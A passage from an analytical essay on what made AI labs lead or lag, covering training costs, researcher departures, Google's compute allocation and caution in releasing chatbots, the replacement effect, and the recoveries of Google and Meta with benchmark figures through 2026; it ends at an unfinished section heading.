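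Eleven people is a tiny fraction of Meta's research staff, yet Meta took 23 months to produce its copy of GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 further motivated the work. DeepMind, the fastest follower, therefore had someone from OpenAI on the project before GPT-3 came out. It also had excellent researchers of its own, and we can't tell how much difference Irving made.

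EleutherAI, a small collective of independent researchers, trained a model with 20 billion parameters by early 2022. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for free. Training took less than a third of the compute used for GPT-3, and the model performed worse than GPT-3.

Cottier also tried to work out how far skill can replace money. If a team rented Nvidia A100 chips at the 2022 list price and ran them at their top speed, GPT-3's training compute would cost about $0.82 million. No team achieves that, so the formula becomes

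cost = $0.82 million × K × D / U

U is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so K = 2 means half the compute went on experiments and failed attempts. D is the share of the list price that the team pays. The costs below come from putting Cottier's examples into the formula.

| Team | U | K | D | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
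| Leading AI company with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Startup with four engineers who have each trained billion-parameter models for a year | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years of such experience between them | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The best team pays about a ninth as much as the least experienced one. Part of that gap comes from D, which depends more on owning chips or signing a long contract than on skill. Without D, the best team pays about a quarter as much. Cottier chose the values partly by intuition, and warned that the share of top speed a team achieves doesn't rise evenly with experience.

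A fourfold saving could decide whether a startup can afford to build a model, but it is small next to the roughly 1,600-fold growth in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The formula also assumes that the team ends up with a good model. Meta's Behemoth shows that a rich company can use a great deal of compute and still have nothing worth releasing, so skill is probably worth more than the formula implies.

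Staff have come to account for more of the cost of developing frontier models since 2022. Cottier estimated that compute made up 87 percent of the combined cost of compute and salaries for a model like GPT-3. In 2024, he and other researchers estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of frontier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The two estimates don't count exactly the same costs, but pay has clearly become a major expense. Teams have also grown, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors. Since developers now keep most of their methods secret, a competitor that wants to know how a frontier model works may have to hire someone who built one.

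### Where the experts went

Eight people wrote Google's transformer paper in 2017. None of them works at Google now.

| Author | Left Google | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | His own startup, later the blockchain company NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 (had been an intern) | Cohere, which he co-founded |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive, which designs medicines |
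| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI, then Anthropic |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI in Tokyo |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021, and again in 2026 | Character.AI, then OpenAI |

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. He left in frustration after helping to build the LaMDA chatbot, which Google was slow to turn into a product, and co-founded the chatbot startup Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, in a deal that also required Shazeer to return, according to Quartz (2026). He became one of the leaders of Gemini, then left for OpenAI in June 2026.

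Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left with three other well-known researchers to start a company, Discovery Loop.

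Dario Amodei worked for two of the presumed leaders before he helped found a company that overtook them. He left Baidu for Google Brain in 2015 and moved in 2016 to OpenAI, where he became vice-president of research. At the end of 2020 he left with several colleagues, who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction and wanted more emphasis on safety, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on the 2020 scaling-law paper. Amodei was named last on both papers, a place that often goes to the person who led the work.

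Meta lost most of the people behind Llama in a similar way. Fourteen researchers wrote the first Llama paper in February 2023. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left that spring to found Mistral in Paris with Arthur Mensch, who had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 had left Meta, and five of them, including the two founders, had gone to Mistral.

Meta then tried to replace the experts it had lost. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop reported that Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

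Although these sums were new, some AI researchers were already highly paid in 2016. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reported that OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million that year. That was over a quarter of the $7 million the non-profit spent on pay and benefits for all its employees.

Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, also left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. But enough recruits stayed to build the Muse models, which brought Meta close to the frontier.

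### Who kept their staff

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many of each laboratory's hires were still there two years later. Anthropic's figure covers 2021 to early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) reported that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

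SignalFire's next report (SignalFire, 2026) has no new retention figures for individual laboratories. The newest comparison comes from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan published Zeki's results in August 2026.

| Laboratory | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Nolan) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Nolan) |
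|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of loyalty because it also depends on how fast a laboratory is growing. If two laboratories each lose 100 people, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. Combining the ratio with the growth rate gives a rough estimate of how many people leave. Anthropic, which grew by 152 percent a year and hired 22 people for each one who left, would have lost about 7 people a year for every 100 it had at the start. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. The growth rates are averages over several years, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that Anthropic keeps more of its people.

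In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left. Its share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, whose skills DeepMind most needed, made up 19.2 percent of the leavers but 15.6 percent of the people who joined.

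Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for leaving included large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Some had joined to do open-ended science and ended up building products. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper have left.

### Whether talent brings success or follows it

Anthropic is the best evidence that the right people come before compute. In 2021 it had no product, data centre or users. Two years later, Cottier and colleagues estimate, it trained Claude 2 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half of what Google used for PaLM 2 and one of the largest training runs known at the time. Investors and cloud companies paid for that compute because of the founders and their work at OpenAI. Mistral likewise raised about €105 million within weeks of its founding, before it had released anything.

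Companies with more compute, money and success also find it easier to attract researchers. Top researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to choose their technical approach. When Shazeer and Jumper left Google, its next large model was late, and Kahn noted that Gemini was often outside the top five on benchmark rankings that June. Kahn doubted that money alone explained the departures, since both men were already rich, and thought Jumper would have moved only for a better scientific opportunity. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which could make early shareholders far richer.

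Anthropic's retention is hard to interpret for the same reason. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who hadn't received one, and most people stayed anyway. Loyalty to the company's mission could explain this, but so could the shares of early employees, which had risen many times in value. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about newcomers who join for the money.

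Google's hiring and its results have recently moved in opposite directions. In 2023, when it was struggling to catch up with ChatGPT, it was attracting 12 people for each one it lost. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was 2 to 1, and within weeks Google was back among the top three laboratories. Losing famous researchers evidently didn't stop it, but those researchers may have contributed to its recovery before they left. Shazeer had been leading Gemini until June, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google claimed to have already begun training Gemini 4. If the departures do damage, it may only appear in later models.

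Departures have had more time to affect OpenAI. It lost Amodei's group at the end of 2020, then released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 it lost Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, and it still has the second-best model. An already successful laboratory seems able to replace even its most important people, because it has hundreds of others who have worked on frontier models and plenty of compute to offer new hires.

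A few experienced researchers may be necessary to start a frontier laboratory, but most groups that had them didn't succeed. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab had some of the best-known researchers in the field and a lot of money, but four of its co-founders left within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly went back to OpenAI. Mistral had researchers who had worked on Llama and Chinchilla, and it has not reached the frontier either.

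DeepSeek's staffing casts doubt on whether a lab needs even a small international elite. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the roughly 200 researchers behind five DeepSeek papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, more than half had never left the country for education or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad, and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students from leading Chinese universities.

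Chinese AI research had been improving for some time. Cottier and colleagues found that Tencent's papers earned fewer than 10 citations per author in 2010–2016 and more than 30 in 2017–2023, about as many as Microsoft's. By 2023, papers from Google, DeepMind and Meta had also made the methods for training a large language model widely available, so DeepSeek's staff could learn a lot without having worked at those companies.

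DeepSeek's researchers were still an elite, since they came from the best universities in a country of 1.4 billion people. They came close to the frontier but did not lead it, possibly because they were short of chips or lacked knowledge that only people inside the leading laboratories have. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than DeepSeek's models on the Intelligence Index, followed a more international path. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2019 co-wrote a well-known paper extending the transformer with researchers from Google.

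## Organization: who could concentrate resources and release a product

While OpenAI was building GPT-3, Noam Shazeer was at Google and wanted to train a model with a trillion parameters. Google had the chips and much of the talent, but OpenAI got there first. People often put this down to culture, which is hard to test, because almost any winner looks bold afterwards and almost any loser looks slow. Four narrower questions have answers that somebody could check:

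1. Who can give half of the company's AI chips to one project?
2. How many people can block the project, or the release of a product based on it?
3. Who bears the cost if the product makes a mistake in public?
4. What would the product do to the company's existing revenue?

David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI, recalls in Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he demonstrated GPT-2 to three Microsoft executives, including Satya Nadella, at the last meeting before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's leaders could evidently commit a lot of money to one bet on language models, but they backed another company's researchers.

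### How Google Brain divided its chips

Luan was roughly the 30th person to join OpenAI. After two and a half to three years there, he led Google's work on large language models for about a year and helped run Google Brain, then started the company Adept in 2022.

He told the podcast that Brain allocated computing through the Brain Credit Marketplace. Researchers received credits to spend on chips, at a price that depended on supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade "like 19 or 20" colleagues not to do their own work.

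This limits how many chips a project can get. Suppose, for example, that 400 researchers have one credit each and share 4,000 chips. If everyone spends their credit, each credit buys 10 chips, so a researcher who persuades 19 colleagues to pool their credits gets 200 chips, or 5 percent of the total. Getting half the chips would take 199 colleagues. A project needs fewer colleagues when other researchers aren't using their credits, because the price of a chip falls.

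Luan thought Google should have told Shazeer to take half of its TPUs. If it had, he said, "I think they would have destroyed us." He remembered waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed that Shazeer was doing the same thing with more chips and would finish first.

At OpenAI, Luan saw his job as managing a portfolio. He persuaded people to gather around a few good ideas, moved resources to whatever was working and closed down some of what wasn't. He said Google did not work this way when he was there. OpenAI also cared less about novelty. When Luan was helping Alec Radford finish the GPT-2 paper, the section on the model's design was only about a paragraph long because the design was standard, and they joked that the field's veterans would hate it. Google researchers had more reason to worry about how the field would judge their work, because for a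 time Google tied their promotions to outside recognition of their research, according to Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), a blog post by a researcher Google had just laid off.

### Whether Luan's account holds up

Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who both left Google to start companies, also described the marketplace in The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Goldie said that people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Shazeer described the same system to Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), but as a strength of Google Brain. He compared it to a universal basic income in which everyone had one credit and could combine it with other people's.

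Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told Latent Space in February 2026 that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan. Dean had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split up Google's resources. One team in Brain was working on large language models, others in Brain and Google Research on models that combine text and images, and DeepMind had its own projects of both kinds. Dean wanted a single project, and the memo led to Gemini. His complaint is a little different from Luan's, because Google could have abolished the credits and still had several groups building similar models.

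Luan had a stake in this account. He was responsible for part of OpenAI's success, and when he gave the interview he was recruiting for Adept, which he expected to beat the large laboratories through the same kind of focus. He also joined Google only after GPT-3, so he could not have seen firsthand why Google didn't build it first.

Google's record also suggests that the credits were less of an obstacle than Luan thought. Meena took at least a third as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM, which Google announced a year before it merged Brain with DeepMind, took about eight times as much as GPT-3. Whatever the rules for ordinary projects, Google ran very large jobs when enough people wanted them.

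DeepMind is a bigger problem for Luan's explanation. Its managers directed research much more closely than Brain's did. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on its Go program AlphaGo, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that he had plenty of computing power. So DeepMind could concentrate its chips on one project, and it chose games and proteins. OpenAI's leaders could also concentrate their chips, but they chose language. The marketplace probably explains why people at Brain who believed in scaling, like Shazeer, couldn't act on that belief alone, but it doesn't explain why nobody above them stepped in.

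### The case for letting researchers choose

Google Brain's researchers had produced the transformer because they were free to choose their projects. The former Brain researcher's blog post also credits that freedom with the TensorFlow software, the TPU, large improvements to Google Translate and the JAX programming library, all of which began as pure research and later had a significant effect on profits. Nobody knew what deep learning could do in its early years, so it made sense to let researchers decide what to work on.

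The post gives several other reasons for a company to pay for open-ended research. Famous researchers attract other good engineers. Publishing an idea gets the whole field working on it, which helped Google as long as few other companies could offer the results to a billion users. A company with experts on staff can also respond quickly when a competitor surprises it. According to the post, however, Google often failed to turn its inventions into products, and spending on prestige and publishing ideas for the whole field made less sense than before. Google had invested $400 million in Anthropic, which looked like a hedge against its own laboratories.

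Shazeer defends the credits because they encouraged people to admit when an idea wasn't working. If one leader hands out all the chips, hundreds of groups have a reason to tell that leader their project is going well and needs more. A researcher with a personal allowance loses nothing by dropping a bad idea and trying another. Shazeer also saw advantages in the more centralized Gemini project, where people collaborate more and five groups are less likely to build the same thing, and he wanted a mixture of the two.

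Shazeer estimated, half-jokingly, that an idea a brilliant researcher is certain about has a 2 percent chance of working. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 100 independent ideas has an 87 percent chance of at least one success, and one that tests 20 has a 33 percent chance. A company that gives most of its chips to one model can run fewer tests. Concentrating chips this way makes sense once somebody has found an idea worth scaling up, but it is an inefficient way to search for one.

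Google has since moved a long way towards central control of its chips, but this disrupted some researchers' work and did not make the company better at choosing what to use the chips for. According to Dai, a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Antonoglou thought that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and that Gemini's managers were giving post-training too little compute. He left that year to co-found ReflectionAI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which relied on reinforcement learning.

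Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs with long-term research. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, spends an hour a week reviewing how much compute each team uses, according to the newsletter ARPU, so he clearly can reallocate chips. Goldie still preferred running her own startup, where she doesn't have to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". To keep her, Google had offered about as much computing power as she later obtained after raising $335 million.

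### Why Google did not release Meena or LaMDA

Google had a good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the project on the side around 2018, according to Fox Business' 2023 account, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It became Meena, which Google announced in January 2020. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, explained that Google would not offer a public demonstration for the time being because of safety and bias challenges, but might release the model itself in the coming months.

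The Meena team had wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, which Google had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military drones. A spokesman later said that Meena had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred a wider release for various reasons over the years.

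Shazeer joined the project, and the team added data and compute and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use it and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked to put a demonstration online. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives did not release a public version. In May 2021 Pichai showed two recorded conversations on stage, in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Pichai personally asked Shazeer and De Freitas to stay but did not promise a release, and they left late that year to found Character.AI.

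Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, says the company decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. Google later fired Lemoine, saying that his claim lacked merit and that he had broken its confidentiality rules.

Blocking a product takes fewer people than blocking a training run. A researcher whose colleague refuses to lend compute credits can ask someone else, but a product team can't choose a different safety review. If a product must pass five reviews and has an 80 percent chance at each, it gets through about one time in three. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how many reviews Meena faced.

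Google had good reason to worry about releasing a chatbot. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and Google's own LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Entrepreneur reported that when an employee asked at a staff meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity, Dean replied that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. According to Gizmodo, Google feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in its other products, whereas OpenAI had no search engine or email service to protect.

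Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. LaMDA had become safer over the years, but it can't have improved enough in ten weeks to explain why Google changed its mind about releasing a chatbot. ChatGPT's success had given Google more reason to release one soon. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

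Dean gave Patel a further reason in 2025. Google's staff had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, so the company knew that people liked it. But Google expected chatbots to be as accurate as a search engine, and they were often wrong. It didn't see how useful they would be for tasks people don't use a search engine for, such as writing a note to a vet or summarizing a page. Dean may prefer to remember a misjudgement rather than a fear of losing advertising revenue, but his explanation fits what Google did. It was already using language models where users couldn't see them, such as in interpreting search queries, and held back only the chatbots.

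### The replacement effect

Releasing a chatbot could also have reduced Google's search revenue. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues that chatbots would transform search. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate when the new product would replace profits it already earns, which economists now call the replacement effect.

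Suppose an established company makes a profit of 100 from its existing product, and a new product would earn 60 but reduce the old profit by 50. Launching the new product would raise the company's total profit by 10. A newcomer with no existing profit to lose would gain the full 60. If launching costs 30, counting the risk of embarrassment, only the newcomer should launch, even if both companies are equally competent and have the same technology.

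Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave the main reply in 1982. The calculation assumes that the old profit is safe as long as the established company does nothing. If a rival will launch the product anyway, the company loses the 50 whatever it does, so its own launch is worth 60 to it as well.

| | Profit if it holds back | Profit if it launches | Gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival will launch | 100 | 50 + 60 = 110 | 10 |
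| A rival will launch anyway | 50 | 50 + 60 = 110 | 60 |

The lower row assumes that the established company wins the whole new market. Gilbert and Newbery analysed a contest for a patent, which only one company can win, but nobody has a patent on chatbots. If the two companies split the new market equally, the established one ends up with 80 instead of 50, a gain of 30.

The company's best choice therefore depends on q, the probability it assigns to having a rival. The expected gain from launching is 10 × (1 − q) + 60 × q, or 10 + 50q. Launching costs 30, so the company should launch only if q is above 40 percent. If it expected to share the market, it would break even only if it were certain of a rival.

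This fits Google's timing well. Before November 2022, no competitor had a popular chatbot, and Google held LaMDA back. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Google launched its own chatbot. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet" and release LaMDA. He also predicted that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT, but it did not. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT still had most of the American chatbot market two years after its launch. A company that waits for a rival to appear may lose much of the 60.

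The evidence that Google reasoned in this way is indirect. Current and former employees said that executives worried about the effect of public demonstrations on search advertising as well as on the company's reputation. Google's official reasons did not include revenue. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in March 2023 the person in charge of Bard told staff that it was "not search". That might have been an attempt to protect search, or a sensible description of a product that made things up.

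Dean's account suggests that Google may also have got the numbers wrong. If people mostly use chatbots for things they would never have typed into a search engine, a chatbot takes away less of the profit from search. Suppose it takes 20 instead of 50. The established company then gains 40 from launching with no rival in sight, more than the launch cost of 30. On those figures, Google should have released LaMDA in 2020 or 2021 despite the lost search profit.

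The replacement effect applies to selling a chatbot, not to training a language model. Google could have built GPT-3 and used it to improve search without taking anything from its advertising business. The effect also explains little about Amazon or Apple, because a chatbot isn't an obvious substitute for online shopping or phones. Amazon's problems with Alexa came from limited access to data and chips and from managers who wanted results each quarter. The effect fits Microsoft better, because Microsoft had a small share of web search and so risked little by putting OpenAI's technology into Bing in February 2023.

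### Whether anyone could see the focus beforehand

OpenAI was working on Dota 2 and a robot hand at the same time as GPT, and it looks focused in hindsight because GPT worked. GPT grew out of a researcher's own interests rather than a plan from the top. In the Latent Space interview, the host recalled that Radford had become obsessed with transformers and with analysing the sentiment of Reddit posts, and Luan agreed. That sounds much like how researchers worked at Google Brain.

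Luan says that Ilya Sutskever constantly predicted that data centres would cover the world, but that the direction became clear to OpenAI only when results started to come in. OpenAI then put its resources behind GPT, while Google left its own promising projects to compete with each other. An outsider could have noticed this by mid-2020, as Gwern Branwen did, but not much earlier.

Plenty of focused organizations have done badly, including Luan's own company, Adept. It raised $420 million to build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer), and he said everything it did served that goal. He was right that agents would matter. But he also expected companies that concentrated on general-purpose models to be squeezed by Meta's free models and by the biggest spenders, and two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now lead the field. Amazon hired Luan and part of his team in June 2024,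 a few months after the interview. Inflection, which concentrated on a friendly chatbot, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft that March. IBM concentrated on Watson for years and sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

Over the last two years, opinions of Google as an organization have quickly followed its results. Late in 2025, Gemini 3 beat its rivals and alarmed OpenAI. In February 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought Google could no longer be called a sleeping giant. By August, Google had missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and blamed departures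 and poor allocation of compute.

Engineers gave a more specific explanation in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). They said that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and had neglected programming. If they are right, Google's search business was still shaping what the company built three years after ChatGPT, even though it had centralized its chips. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

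Google then reorganized. Hassabis became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and promised to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). One engineer told Nolan that a huge reorganization is Google's usual answer when something isn't working. Eight weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon put Google back among the top three. The new structure may not be the reason, because Google had already said in early August that it had begun training Gemini 4.

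## What lagging companies changed to catch up, and which startups failed

Google had the same search logs when it fell behind as when Gemini 4 returned it to the top. If a company's standing changes while its user data stays the same, something else must have caused the change, so attempts to catch up are a useful test of the 2016 argument. They are less useful for choosing between rival explanations, because a company in trouble tends to change its leaders, chips and methods at the same time.

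### Google after December 2022

In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Sundar Pichai moved teams from other work to chatbots. The hurry cost Google's parent company about $100 billion of its market value in a day the following February, after Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in an advert.

The bigger change came in April 2023, when Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Demis Hassabis and gave the combined laboratory one main project, Gemini. The first version arrived eight months later. Google reported that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0 percent on the MMLU exam questions with 32 attempts at each question, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4 with one attempt. With one attempt, Ultra scored 83.7 percent. A year after the alarm, Google was roughly level with a model that OpenAI had released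 nine months earlier.

Google did not take the lead until 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro topped LMArena that March, and in November Gemini 3 did well enough that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI.

User data explains little of how Google caught up. Google already had its search logs when it was behind. Chatbot conversations were the most relevant user data and the only kind that grew quickly at Google, but it caught up with far fewer of them than OpenAI had. In March 2025, ChatGPT was receiving more than eight times as many queries as the Gemini app.

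The merger fits the timing better, because Google already had the chips and researchers in 2022 and mainly lacked a single project. But Google also rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024, kept adding chips, and could copy whatever OpenAI had shown to work.

Google's standing then changed too quickly in 2026 for any of these explanations to account for it. The table shows how far the best models from Google and Meta trailed the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and it gives gaps because the tests kept changing. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's first Muse Spark model a score of 52 in April, but its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave the same model 43 by July.

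| Date (2026) | Leader and score | Google's gap | Meta's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 7 | 5 |
| Later in September, new tests | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 12 | 5 |
| 28 October, new tests again | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | 0 | 15 |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 4 | 21 |

Gemini's April score comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the index made at the end of May. Meta's last two gaps are for Muse Wonder. A related model, Muse Wonder Full, may score a few points higher.

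Google went from first place to 12 points behind and back to first place in under seven months. It had its search logs and chips throughout. The ranking counts only released models, so a laboratory that misses a deadline drops down the table even if its researchers are doing as well as before. Changes over a few months are therefore weak evidence about the causes of leadership, and changes over two or three years are better evidence.

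Google did fix one weakness. Its engineers had complained that the company neglected programming in 2025, but when Carbon came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5, on a separate index for coding agents.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's recovery is the better test because Meta started much further behind and changed almost everything except its user data. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the index at its release in April 2025, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout scored 13. Meta had published more flattering figures, some of them from unreleased versions (Fortune, 2026), so it makes sense to check its claims against outside tests.

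In June 2025 Meta bought a stake in the data company Scale AI, put its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs and began an expensive hiring campaign. Wang had not led a research laboratory before. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency would work where Meta's established AI organization had struggled. Over the next nine months the laboratory rebuilt its whole pretraining system, according to The Decoder.

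The result was Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Its score of 52 put it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Llama, it was closed, so outsiders couldn't download it. It was strong at reasoning and understanding images but weaker at office tasks, where it was rated 1,427, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

Part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from progress across the field. The Llama 4 models answered without reasoning first, and by 2026 every serious developer knew how to train a model to reason, partly because DeepSeek had published its method. Meta would probably have gained many points even with its old staff.

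Meta's models then improved steadily. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives comparable scores of 43 for the April model, 51 for the July model and 54 for the August model, which tied with xAI for third place among American laboratories. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the September model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 61, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at little more than half the cost per task.

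In October, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the next step on its "scaling ladder". Forlini's *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026) reported that the models beat GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in areas such as coding and memory on Meta's own benchmarks. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) found that on paper the models matched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol but not Opus 5.5, and that high prices and weak support for businesses held them back.

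Muse Wonder did less well on Artificial Analysis' independent index, scoring 44 at a cost of $6.95 per task, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 two weeks earlier, at $1.27 per task.

Meta's models probably didn't get worse between September and October. The new tests were harder, and Artificial Analysis found that they spread the models out. When every good model passes most of the questions, the scores bunch together, which hides real differences. On 2 September, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese startup Zhipu, was one point behind Muse Spark 1.3, but in October it scored 32. Meta may have been further from the frontier in the summer than it appeared. Muse Wonder Full still had the best result on one of the index's three office-work tests, and the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity.

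Meta had already trained Llama 4 on its users' public posts, so that data doesn't explain Muse Spark's success. Compute explains part of it. Forlini reported that Meta planned to spend $145 billion on compute in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. But Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of chips when Llama 4 failed. It changed its people, training system and organization more than its chips, and it changed those three together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

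User data may help Meta in another way. One of Muse Wonder's main features is remembering what matters to each person, and Muse Spark came with shopping and health modes that draw on data from Meta's platforms, according to daily.dev. Hagiu and Wright would call this learning about one user. It gives people a reason to stay with Meta's assistant but doesn't make the underlying model better than Anthropic's. The assistant, also called Muse, reached the top of Apple's App Store in September.

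### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

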